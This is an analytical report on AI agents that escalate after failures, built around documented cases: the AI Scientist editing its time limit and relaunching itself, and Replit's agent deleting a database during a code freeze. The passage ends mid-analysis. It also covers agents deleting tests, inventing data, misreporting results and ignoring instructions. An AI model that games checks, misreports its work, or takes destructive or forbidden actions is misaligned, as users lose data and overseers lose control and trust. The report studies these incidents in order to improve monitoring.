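# AI agents that escalate to harmful actions while retrying after failure: the documented cases and what monitoring could have caught

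## What counts as escalation after repeated failure

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. People use agents to write and repair software, run experiments and manage files, so an agent's mistakes can change things outside the conversation. In some of the worst cases, the agent meets an ordinary error or block, tries again, and ends up doing something larger and more harmful than the task called for.

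In 2024, a research agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI edited a time limit on its own experiments. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database (the live data that users depend on) during a code freeze, when nobody may change the software. Whether either event counts as escalation depends on how the word is defined and on what the surviving evidence can support.

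### The agent loop

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides an agent into a model and a harness. The model takes in text and returns text, and never acts directly. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that runs its chosen actions, returns the results to it and sets limits.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle. The harness gives the model the user's request, general instructions, a list of tools and the history so far. The model replies with text, a request to use a tool (such as running a command or editing a file), or both. The harness runs the requested tool and passes the output back to the model. This exchange repeats until the model replies with text alone, which the user gets as the answer. The number of rounds is unlimited unless a developer sets a cap.

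OpenAI's coding agent Codex works similarly. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness adds each tool's output to the prompt and queries the model again, so earlier failures normally stay in the prompt. Bolin also points out that the agent's output includes both its closing message and the changes it makes to the machine. Someone who reads only the message can easily miss a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not call for.

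The full ordered record of a run is its trajectory. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, a study of coding agents at Meta, write it as

(u₁, a₁, acc₁, o₁, …, uₜ, aₜ, accₜ, oₜ)

where u stands for the user's messages, a for the model's messages and stated reasoning, acc for its actions and o for the results. The next action depends on everything in that sequence. A trajectory monitor is a program, often another language model, that reads the sequence during the run and flags or interrupts it. If the harness must wait for a verdict before it carries out an action, the monitor is a blocking check. Meta's engineers did not want to slow their developers down, so they built an asynchronous observer, which reads alongside the agent and may deliver its warning after the action.

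### What an error does to the next action

An obstacle is anything that stops the agent's current attempt, such as an error, a refusal, a time limit or a missing permission. It reaches the model as text, which designers intend to prompt another try. The Model Context Protocol, for example, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A change to it, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, puts certain errors into the model's context so that the model can correct itself and continue without a human.

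If an agent's task is to make a program's tests pass, the task is unfinished while an error keeps recurring, and the obvious next action is one that would make the error stop appearing. But the retry loop has no built-in way to distinguish fixing the cause of the error from disabling whatever reported it.

Agents do not always keep trying after an error, though. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, deliberately made tool calls fail for five OpenAI models, up to GPT-6 Astra. When the error text said only that a permission was missing or that a rate limit (a cap on how often a program may call a service) had been reached, the agents ended their turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. These agents had no command line, so they had fewer ways to escalate than a coding agent has. For expired logins, error text suggesting a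 terminal command the agents could not run cut recovery from 82% to 45%. A reviewer should therefore keep the exact text of every error, since it may have influenced what the agent did next.

### From a failing test to a deleted one

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that calculates shipping costs. One automated test, which compares the program's answer with the right one, is failing. The agent changes the rounding rule, then the way the program reads a parcel's weight, but the test fails after each change. Then it deletes the test file, runs the remaining tests and reports that everything passes.

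The error no longer appears, but the fault remains. Both repairs changed the program the developer had asked the agent to change, whereas the deletion removed the means of finding the fault. The deletion does little harm here because the developer can restore the file from an earlier version in a minute.

Coding agents have tampered with tests in real use. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, cites three in which the agent changed what the tests expected instead of fixing the code.

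Zhong and colleagues built coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by breaking its instructions. On one set of tasks, allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating did not depend on retrying with feedback. Letting agents stop and flag the task for a human made more difference for some models. It cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but changed Claude Opus 4.1's much less. For the OpenAI models at least, the lack of an accepted way to give up seems to have caused much of the cheating.

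### In-context reward hacking

Reward hacking is when a system earns a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The term comes from model training. In-context reward hacking happens within a single run, without retraining, when repeated feedback raises the score but doesn't serve the real goal.

An early demonstration is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, July 2024), in which one model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both an author and a judge. The experiment started with 23 college application essays by human writers. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and added comments. The author rewrote the essay in response, and the cycle ran five times. Three human annotators and a second copy of the judge then scored each version against the same rubric, seeing one essay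 at a time and none of the exchange behind it.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores levelled off and then fell in the last round. The scores from the judge without the history stayed close to the human scores, so the gap cannot be explained only by the model being poor at grading essays. Grammar was the only item on which both human and machine scores kept rising.

Model size and shared context affected the severity. The larger model, GPT-4, also gave inflated scores, but human scores of its later essays improved. Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same history, a gap opened between the judge's scores and human scores, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different amounts, the gap was not statistically significant.

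Newer models have long since replaced both of these, and the finding on size has not held up as a general rule. In the ImpossibleBench tests, more capable models mostly cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The basic effect persists, however. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two tests in each of 184 coding problems and fed failed tests back to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six did worse after the feedback, in part because they rewrote correct programs to fit the wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse with each round, whereas it had kept improving when the tests were correct.

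*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found across ten models that a model tends to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action appears in its own earlier turn than when a user presents the same action afresh. Simply telling the model that it had produced the action had little effect.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a working system, an early prototype in which one model rewrote the instructions of another that graded code. The first model replaced the whole grading rubric with a placeholder. The grader then returned unusable prose, the harness recorded a default 3 out of 5 for everything, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Agents also tend to reuse an exploit once they have found it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted a flaw in a word game and let agents keep their memory over ten games. Some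 models first exploited the flaw after several games and then almost always did so again, while two others never exploited it.

Pan and colleagues measured essay scores, and their agents had no files they could damage. The study deliberately left side effects to other researchers, who had found that rewriting tweets for engagement also made them more toxic. The study is good evidence that feedback can lead a model to improve its score at the expense of the task's purpose, but a reviewer who suspects that an agent will damage a computer system needs a separate test, because the study provides no evidence of that.

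### A four-part test

Escalation is a response to an obstacle that reaches further, is harder to undo, or breaks a limit that earlier attempts had kept. To uphold a charge of harmful escalation, a reviewer should be able to establish all of the following:

1. An obstacle appears in the record.
2. A later action responds to that obstacle.
3. That action reaches further than the earlier attempts, is harder to undo, or breaks a limit they had kept.
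4. The harm or risk was no part of the task.

The shipping example meets all four criteria. The test failed, the agent removed the source of the failure message, that source was outside the program the agent was repairing, and the developer had not asked for fewer tests.

The link between obstacle and response is usually the hardest to establish, because an action that follows a failure isn't necessarily a response to it. If an agent fails to send an email at noon and deletes a folder at five while working on another request, the two events may be unrelated. A link is more credible if the agent's stated reasoning just before the action mentions the error, if the action changes whatever caused the error, or if the agent immediately returns to the blocked step afterwards.

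Reach is judged by comparing an agent's later actions with its earlier ones in the same run. In Gui's experiments on 20 hard programming tasks, the agents typically began with honest work. When that stalled, they searched for an existing answer, first in the project's history and eventually across the whole disk. Gui ranked these searches by how far they departed from what an engineer could legitimately reach. The test counts risk as well as harm so that it covers cases like this one, where the agents did no damage because they could not alter the files.

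An agent that takes more actions after a failure is not necessarily extending its reach. *SecondChance* (2026) found that some models never corrected an error and kept changing the item the error had affected, for instance by turning on roaming again for the same phone line or buying data for it. Turning on roaming again repeats an earlier action, but buying data spends money and might count as reaching further if the earlier steps had cost nothing.

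An agent may break a technical limit, such as a time limit, or a standing constraint, which is an instruction that holds for the whole run or longer, such as "change nothing without permission". In either case, the reviewer needs the original wording. The request matters just as much, because deleting a test could have been part of the task if the developer had told the agent to remove obsolete ones.

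### Grades of evidence

Each part of the test can rest on one of three grades of evidence. The strongest is a log that the harness or the affected system recorded as the event happened. The second is a report from a witness who saw the event or its results. The weakest is a reviewer's inference from other facts that something happened. A post-incident account, meaning any explanation that the agent, the user, the vendor or the model's developer gives afterwards, counts as a witness report at most.

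| Part of the test | Shown in logs | Reported by a witness | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | The test's failure message, with its time | The developer recalls seeing the test fail | The agent made two repairs in a row, so something was probably failing |
| Response | Reasoning about the failure, then the deletion, then a new test run | The developer watched the deletion follow the failure | The file vanished soon after the failure |
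| Further reach | A list of every file the agent changed, in order | The developer describes the earlier repairs | The backup lacks only the test file |
| Outside the task | The text of the request | The developer recalls the request | Few developers would want a useful test deleted |

A charge of escalation is only as strong as its weakest part. In the complaint that Zhong and colleagues quote, the developer's account is the only evidence for the failing tests and the deletion, and the connection between them is an inference. Even a complete trajectory leaves some doubt about the connection, since the reasoning a model states before acting may not be what caused the action.

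### Mistakes, stalls and misuse

A single mistaken command can do as much damage as an escalation. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 76 of the 290 reports involve an agent pursuing the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. Another 50 involve the wrong scope, such as searching a whole home directory for a file in one project. If no obstacle came first, these are errors of understanding rather than escalation. The same is true of many side effects in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found that many models, when asked for one limited change, also updated linked items or notified extra people even though nothing had blocked them.

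An agent that merely stalls in a loop meets an obstacle and keeps responding to it, but its actions never reach further. Nanda and colleagues treat three or more consecutive uses of the same or a similar tool call as a key sign of a loop. Their classifier found loops in 5.21% of about 42,800 sessions at Meta, and changes that the user had not requested in 6.62%. The second figure is not an estimate of escalation, because it counts unrequested changes whether or not a failure came first. Stalling may have a fairly mechanical cause, at least in small models. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial ones. Recording a failed call in the history raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54 among four candidate actions. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of what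 the error message said.

Deliberate misuse by a person does not meet the test. If the user asks for the harm, the harm is the task. If an outsider hides instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection, the agent is responding to the attacker and not to an obstacle. An Anthropic engineering article on blocking risky actions also separates prompt injection from overeager behaviour, honest mistakes and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The article's defence against all four is to block the action, but a reviewer has to know which one occurred, because a better error message will not stop an attacker. Anthropic uses the label "scope escalation" for an incident that began when a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The label can mislead because it describes how wide the action went, and a reviewer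 would still have to find an earlier error or block to count the incident as escalation after failure.

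## Checking a reported case against the code: the AI Scientist's time limit

In 2024, Sakana AI's research agent raised an experiment's time limit after the experiment ran out of time. Sakana also released the agent's code and prompts, which let outsiders check the story against the program. One of them did, and concluded that the edit was much more ordinary than the clear case of escalation it first appears to be.

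### A research agent with a retry loop

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a system that carries out machine learning research from start to finish. A language model proposes an idea, tests it in code, writes a paper about the results and reviews the paper, all for less than $15. Sakana built the system with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The developers ran it themselves on small experiments, and no customer relied on it.

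Each project began with a template, a small working program that the developers supplied. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The agent had to change the template's main file, `experiment.py`, to test the new idea. It made its changes through Aider, an open-source coding assistant that lets a language model edit files.

The harness then ran the edited file. If the program crashed or took too long, the harness returned the error to Aider, which could repair the code and try again up to four times. If the program finished, Aider took notes on the results, revised its plan and prepared the next experiment, with a maximum of five experiments. Aider could see the history of the run at every step.

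Experiments often failed in this loop. On the language-modelling template, the four models the developers tried produced 172 ideas that passed a novelty check, but only 94 of those got through the experiments. The loop treated time-outs, like crashes, as errors for Aider to fix. When an experiment ran too long, the developers would have wanted Aider to make the program faster, but raising the time limit would also remove the error.

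### Three odd episodes

The best-known episode is the time-out. Sakana AI's launch post included screenshots of the agent's edits, and a reader later transcribed the agent's explanation from one of them. The agent begins with "Run 2 timed out after 7200 seconds" (two hours), then proposes changing `experiment.py` to "Increase the timeout limit or add a mechanism to handle timeouts". The edit raised the limit to four hours. Lu and colleagues remark that the agent did this "instead of trying to shorten the runtime", but they do not report whether the run then lasted any longer.

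In another run, the agent added a line to the experiment file that ran the agent's script again. Each copy started another, and the number of running programs grew until a person had to step in. The agent explained that it wanted the next experiment "automatically started after the current one completes", and it did not mention an error.

Programs that train a model usually save a copy of it, known as a checkpoint, every so often. In the remaining episode, the agent changed the code to save a checkpoint after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. Lu and colleagues also mention that the agent sometimes imported unfamiliar software libraries, but they describe no damage from this.

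The same freedom to edit sometimes helped. The developers had forgotten to create a results folder in one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the agent had noticed the resulting error and fixed it. Nobody had asked for that specific repair, but the loop was meant to have the agent change the code until the error stopped.

### The rebuttal from the released code

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, treated the episodes as a warning in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*. The post describes an AI "deliberately editing the code to remove its resource compute restrictions" and sums up the three episodes as an attempt to get more computing time, storage and copies of itself. It connects them to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own continuation. Mowshowitz also called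 the case a harmless toy example and valued it for that reason.

A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, read the released code and objected in the discussion under the post, first to Sakana's account of which file the agent changed. Sakana's launch post says that the agent modified "its own execution script", which suggests that it tampered with the code controlling it. In the release, that code is in a separate file, `perform_experiments.py`, which runs the experiments, sends errors back to Aider and enforces the time limit. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the agent could not modify this file and perhaps could not even see it. The screenshot shows an edit to `experiment.py`, the file that the developers had told the agent to change.

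The details of the edit support the same conclusion. The code in the screenshot reads the computer's clock and compares it with a variable named `og_t0`. The released harness enforces its time limit in a completely different way, but the released templates for `experiment.py` contain timing code with a variable of that name. So nostalgebraist inferred that an earlier template had its own time limit, in the same file as the training code the agent was supposed to rewrite.

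The agent also had no instruction to leave the limit alone. According to nostalgebraist, nothing in the released prompts or code comments identifies the limit as special. The prompts do not mention a time limit, or explain that one part of the system runs the experiments while another part is open to editing. On this reading, the limit was one setting among many, and changing it broke no rule that the agent could have known about.

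In nostalgebraist's view, the relaunch has an even simpler explanation. The developers wrote in the prompt that after each change "we will run the command" that starts the experiment, meaning that the harness would do this by itself. But they also wrote, in capital letters, that the agent's proposed change "MUST USE THIS COMMAND FORMAT". A model could easily take that to mean that its change should include running the command, as the agent's edit did. The agent's stated purpose, to have the next experiment start automatically, fits this reading well.

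To nostalgebraist, the checkpoints were only a foolish waste of time and disk space. An agent trying to gain resources would have little use for a terabyte of nearly identical files.

Another commenter in the same discussion compared the agent to a junior engineer who misunderstands what a failing test is for and gets it to pass by raising its time limit. The commenter agreed that the episodes were weak evidence of anything like resource-seeking, but added that the motive may not matter much. If an agent treats a barrier that people put up as just another obstacle to finishing its task, the barrier fails whether or not the agent understood it. That point holds despite the rebuttal, and it is a reason for developers to put limits where an agent cannot edit them. It does not show that this agent overrode a limit it knew it was not allowed to change.

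### What the released code cannot settle

The rebuttal also has gaps, most of which nostalgebraist acknowledged. The screenshots match nothing in the experiment logs that Sakana released, so an outsider cannot see what the agent tried before the edit or what happened after it. The released templates contain the clock variable but no time limit, so the version in the screenshot is missing. That version might have had a comment beside the limit that warned against changing it.

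The prompts may have changed as well. Lu and colleagues mention that an early version of one paper-writing prompt told the agent always to include certain extra experiments. When the agent had not run them, it sometimes invented a whole table of results, so the developers told it to report only what it had observed. They could also have revised the prompts for experiments. The misreading that nostalgebraist proposes to explain the relaunch is therefore a good guess, but the agent may have seen a slightly different version of the prompt.

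A limit can exist even if nobody told the agent about it. Lu and colleagues write of "our imposed time limits" and of the agent "bypassing the experimenter's imposed constraints", so they plainly regarded the two hours as theirs to set. The released prompts show that the agent probably did not know this, but they cannot show that the developers had left the choice to the agent.

If the harness enforced the time limit, as it does in the released code, the agent's edit to `experiment.py` could not have given the run more time. If the limit was set inside `experiment.py`, the edit would have worked, but the agent was allowed to change that file. The agent did not alter the harness in either case.

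In an issue on the project's GitHub page, where Sakana had published the code, nostalgebraist asked for clarification on these questions. The discussion contains no reply from Sakana. A short reply with the original file and prompt would have settled most of the dispute.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Two of the original developers, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, revisited the episodes two years later as co-authors of *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 anecdotes of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many in the words of the researchers involved. Dharna, Lu and colleagues say they set out to verify each one. Their section on the AI Scientist differs from the 2024 accounts in several ways.

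| | Paper (2024) | Launch post (2024) | *AI Finds A Way* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that the agent changed | The "experiment file" for the relaunch, "the code" for the time limit | "its own execution script" | "its own execution scripts", though the relaunch line is "within the experiment script" |
| Changes to the time limit | "In some cases", and "arbitrarily" | One case | One case, from two hours to four |
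| End of the relaunch | A person intervened | The script called itself endlessly | The script called itself endlessly and crashed |
| Checkpoints | Nearly a terabyte | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Protection around the agent | "minimal direct sandboxing" | Sandboxing offered as a remedy | A "controlled sandbox" |

The last row matters most for a reviewer. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can access or use up. In 2024 the developers wrote that their sandbox was minimal, partly blamed this for the odd behaviour, and urged anyone running the system to isolate it strictly and cap its storage. In 2026 they wrote that they ran the code "within a controlled sandbox", under a section title that describes the agent as breaking out of its constraints. A reader who knows only the later version will think the agent escaped from a secure sandbox.

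The earlier description deserves more trust because the developers wrote it close to the events and had little reason to make their precautions sound worse than they were. It also fits what happened, since a working limit on storage or on the number of running programs would have stopped two of the three episodes early. The two descriptions might be compatible if the developers now use "sandbox" loosely, for any test environment with a time limit. The 2024 paper describes the sandboxing as minimal, so nostalgebraist's statement that "There was no sandbox" goes a little further than the paper does.

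Dharna and colleagues write in their caption to the time-limit screenshot that the agent "doubled down" on the change. The phrase usually describes someone who persists after a setback or a warning. The agent doubled the limit after one reported time-out, and nothing else in the three accounts describes a warning or an earlier failed attempt to raise it.

The later account is not independent evidence either. Several of its sentences repeat the 2024 launch post almost word for word, including the disputed phrase about the execution script, and its screenshots come from the same post. It does not mention nostalgebraist's objection. The AI Scientist episodes needed a correction like the one Dharna and colleagues make to a famous GPT-4 story elsewhere in the collection. They point out that when GPT-4 persuaded a human worker to solve a website's anti-robot puzzle, the researchers running the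 test had themselves suggested hiring someone.

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), a peer-reviewed description of the system published in *Nature* in March 2026, confirms that the template-based version had up to four repair attempts and a limit of 7,200 seconds for each experiment. That limit matches the figure in the screenshot and supports the developers' statement that they set the two hours themselves. But the article's main text and methods do not mention the three episodes or any sandbox, so they don't help determine which file held the limit when the agent changed it.

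### Applying the four-part test

The claim that the agent hit an obstacle in the time-limit episode is well supported. The developers report a time-out, and the agent's explanation includes its exact length. The claim that the agent was responding to the time-out is equally well supported, since its explanation goes directly from the time-out to raising the limit, and its edit changed the setting that had stopped the run. Both findings rest on a screenshot that the developers selected, from a run with no public log, so they count as a witness's report.

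It is unclear whether the edit extended the agent's reach. It would have let the program run past a limit that earlier runs had presumably kept, and if the developers had reserved that limit for themselves, the agent overrode them. But the edit was to the same file as the agent's ordinary edits, and anyone could have reversed it by changing a number back. Without the missing version of `experiment.py`, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent overrode a limit reserved for the developers or changed a setting it was allowed to change.

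The weakest part of the charge is the claim that the risk lay outside the task. The agent's job was to edit this file and fix whatever stopped it from running, and the harness presented time-outs as something to fix. The edit broke no rule in the released prompts, so even a monitor reading the whole run would have found no violation of them. The known risk was two more hours of computing on a small experiment.

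Based on the public record, the episode does not meet the test for harmful escalation. A reviewer can safely say only that, after an experiment timed out, the agent tried to raise the time limit when its developers would have preferred faster code.

The other two episodes had real side effects, since a person had to stop the relaunch and the checkpoints took up a great deal of storage. They fail the test instead because no account mentions an error or a block before either edit. The only episode with a known obstacle did no reported harm, so the three don't form the pattern they seem to when told together.

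Whether an agent misbehaves by raising its time limit depends on the system's design, as two later research agents show. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes agents that run studies with human participants, the coding agent sets its own time limit, up to a ceiling it cannot change. Raising the limit from two hours to four would be normal use of that system if the ceiling allowed it. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a stricter system, which runs each experiment in a container, an isolated environment that it deletes afterwards. The container has a fixed amount of memory and a configurable time limit, by default five to ten minutes. The system also inspects the code before running it and forbids a list of commands, including `os.system`, which the AI Scientist used to relaunch itself. Under either design, a reviewer could tell from the settings which limits the agent was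 allowed to change.

### Keeping the time limit and changing the experiment

An agent that runs out of time can instead leave the limit alone and abandon the plan. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with as little human help as possible. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation of results, while Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments. Three of the attempts failed, and the other led to a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted.

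Trehan and Chopra list "implementation drift" as a main cause of all three failures. When the coding agent hit a technical difficulty, it often replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. This was most noticeable in long training runs, where the agent tended to treat slowness as an error and look for a different method that would finish.

In the clearest example, the plan was to train a model that predicts how an uncertain environment will behave together with a planner that searches through possible future moves. The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training program gave it many at once, and the run completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The run then hit time limits set by the cloud computing service and by Claude Code. Claude Code rewrote the training program around a standard method and dropped the search through future moves, which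 was the main point of the project. It described the new version as preserving the project's core idea while being far more efficient.

The agent that evaluated the results noticed the change and reported that the method's name no longer described what the program did. It called the switch technically sound but a significant departure that the researchers should disclose. Without that check, the project could have produced a paper about a method nobody had tested.

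The agent's own account of the session describes an obstacle and a clear response to it. The case still falls short of escalation, because the agent stayed within the project's files and did nothing that was hard to undo. The response damaged the research, but a reviewer who looked only for deleted files or exceeded limits would miss that. To catch it, the reviewer would need to compare the finished program with the original plan.

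Another of the failed attempts comes closer to the test. The project needed software that simulates the card game Hanabi, and the agent kept choosing an unmaintained library. The researchers told it to use an alternative, and it did. But when an unrelated error occurred later, the agent wrongly attributed the error to the replacement and went back to the old library, against the instruction. The result was only a broken experiment, but the same behavior could do real damage if the instruction protected something valuable.

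In the remaining failure, one error led to a series of simplifications. The agent had to rebuild Dreamer, an existing system, for comparison. Among other faults, its version received zeros instead of the real rewards it was supposed to learn from. It performed 95% below published results, and the evaluating agent judged any comparison with it worthless.

Trehan and Chopra also found that the models often reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. They traced this partly to the evaluation step, which relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs, and they recommend judging results from the logs. They acknowledge that their study can prove little, because it covers four ideas, has no controlled comparisons, and reports failures that they noticed but did not count systematically. People also stopped most of the failing experiments, so the study cannot show how far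 the agents would have drifted on their own.

The successful attempt also met a failure. It began with a method for detecting harmful requests to a language model, but the first experiment showed that the method did not work well. This time a separate agent was assigned to decide what to do after a failed result, and it changed the project's question from how well the method works to why it fails. The accepted paper reports that negative result.

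## Rebuilding events from partial records: the Replit code-freeze deletion

The main evidence for the Replit deletion is a series of posts on X by the customer, Jason Lemkin, with screenshots of messages the agent produced afterwards. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in his own post, but neither man released the database's logs or a full list of the commands the agent ran. Outsiders therefore have nothing like the released code that let them check the story of the AI Scientist's time limit. The posts are still enough to date most of the events and to show that some details in the press reports are wrong or have no known source.

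### Nine days of vibe coding

Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell software by subscription. In July 2025 he set out to build a working app in 30 days by vibe coding, or describing the software in ordinary language and leaving the code to an AI. A Spanish blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quotes a Fast Company report that the app was a front end for a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database ran on Replit. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

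At first, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and didn't mind having run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). But Gil writes in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent had started overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs. It had also invented people, put fake entries in the company's database and written a fake algorithm that made the app seem to work.

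Calling the database that Lemkin lost a "production" database slightly overstates its importance. The contacts in it were real, but he described the app as a demo, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. The agent's messages made the damage sound much worse. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* transcribes screenshots in which the agent wrote that business operations were "completely down" and that it had destroyed months of work. The app was about nine days old, though some of the contact data may have been older. Several news outlets repeated the agent's damage estimate, but a reviewer should not copy it into a report.

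### Dating the posts

Reports disagree about the day of the deletion. Gil puts it on day 8 of the trial, while Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, puts it on 18 July, day 9. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's own dated post, which mostly settles the date. He wrote it on 18 July under the heading "Vibe Coding Day 9", but it describes the previous day, when he and the agent had improved the app's main pages by evening, "And then -- it deleted our production database." That places the deletion late on Thursday 17 July or overnight. Masad's statement is consistent with this, since he wrote that he contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, as soon as he saw what had happened.

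The Register's dates seem to run a day late. It dates Lemkin's post about the successful rollback to 19 July, but LatestLY's copy is dated 18 July. It also dates his complaint that the agent was "lying and being deceptive all day" to 18 July, while Athrappully gives 17 July. A time zone difference would explain both. Moving The Register's dates back a day also fixes the trial's day count, because a "Day 7" post cannot be from 17 July if day 9 was 18 July.

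The timeline below uses the corrected dates, and none of its entries is based on a log. "Witness" marks what Lemkin or Masad reported, and "agent only" marks what is known only from the agent's messages. A screenshot is good evidence of what the agent wrote, but much weaker evidence that it was true.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Lemkin begins posting about the trial | User's posts, in Gil | Witness |
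| By 13 July (day 4) | The agent overwrites parts of the app, invents people and adds fake entries to the database | User's posts, in Gil | Witness, with the date inferred |
| 16 July (day 7) | The agent describes its own conduct as "lazy and deceptive" | Agent's message, in Gil | Agent only |
| 17 July (day 8) | The agent hides bugs with fake data and fake reports, and misreports a unit test (an automatic check of one part of a program) | User's posts, in The Register | Witness |
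| Late 17 July or overnight | The database loses its records during a freeze | User's post, in LatestLY, and vendor statement | Witness, with the time inferred |
| 17 or 18 July | A job that processes many records at once fails, and Lemkin presses the agent to explain | User's post, in Athrappully | Witness |
| 17 or 18 July | Database queries return nothing, and the agent runs a database command | Screenshots of the agent's words, in PC Gamer and LatestLY | Agent only |
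| 18 July | The agent puts the loss at 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies | Screenshot of the agent's words, in LatestLY | Agent only |
| By 18 July | The agent tells Lemkin that rollback is impossible | User's post, in LatestLY | Witness to the message, which was false |
| By 18 July | The rollback works | User's post, in LatestLY | Witness |
| 19 or 20 July | The agent breaks a new freeze | User's post, in The Register | Witness |
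| 20 July | Masad confirms the deletion and announces changes | Vendor statement, in LatestLY | Witness |

The Stack points out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The screenshots mostly show the agent answering questions about the deletion afterward, so they cannot replace a step-by-step record of what it did.

The figures for the size of the loss seem better supported than they are, because all three sources probably go back to the agent. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports the loss of data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's company SaaStr, gives the figures as 1,206 and "1,196+". The same plus sign appears in the agent's message, which suggests that SaaStr copied the figures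 from there rather than counting the records itself. The figures may well be right, since SaaStr knew its own data and did not dispute them.

### What the freeze consisted of

Software companies often enforce a code freeze with technical controls, such as withdrawing permission to release new code until the freeze ends. Lemkin's freeze was only text, part of it in `replit.md`, a project file that held his standing instructions to the agent. In its messages, the agent quoted one of them as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". According to heise, the file also required the agent to show every proposed change before making it. These instructions covered the database as well as the code.

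Nothing suggests that a setting, a lock or a missing permission enforced the instruction to freeze the code. SaaStr's article calls enforcing a real freeze "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". Lemkin complained in a post on 18 July that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. After the rollback he tried a more detailed prompt written by another model. The agent still kept to a freeze for no more than "a chat or two", he wrote in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*. A day or two later he posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and seconds after that post the agent broke the next one.

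Masad's reply also suggests that Replit had no control that enforced a code freeze. He wrote that Replit had heard the complaints about code freezes and was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. He would presumably have mentioned such a control if it had already existed.

The agent disobeyed an instruction, and no report describes it getting around a technical barrier. Some of its messages make it sound as if it had broken through a safeguard. One refers to a "code lock", and another tells Lemkin that he "had protection in place specifically to prevent this". The second message goes on to identify that protection as the freeze directives Lemkin had documented.

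The instruction mattered so much because Lemkin's project had only one database. Heise reports that Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. In a later product announcement, excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data". SaaStr admits in its article that it had never imagined this. Any command the agent ran on the database while developing the app therefore reached the real contacts.

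### The command and the empty database

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest transcript of the agent's explanation. The agent first wrote that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in, but that "now the database appears empty", and suggested that something had cleared the data in the meantime. It then wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it panicked on seeing the empty database. It said it had thought the command was safe because a tool called Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". A list headed "how this happened" in PC Gamer's transcript gives the same order: empty queries, panic, then a destructive command.

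This explanation has a serious problem. If the database was already empty when the agent ran the command, the command did not empty it.

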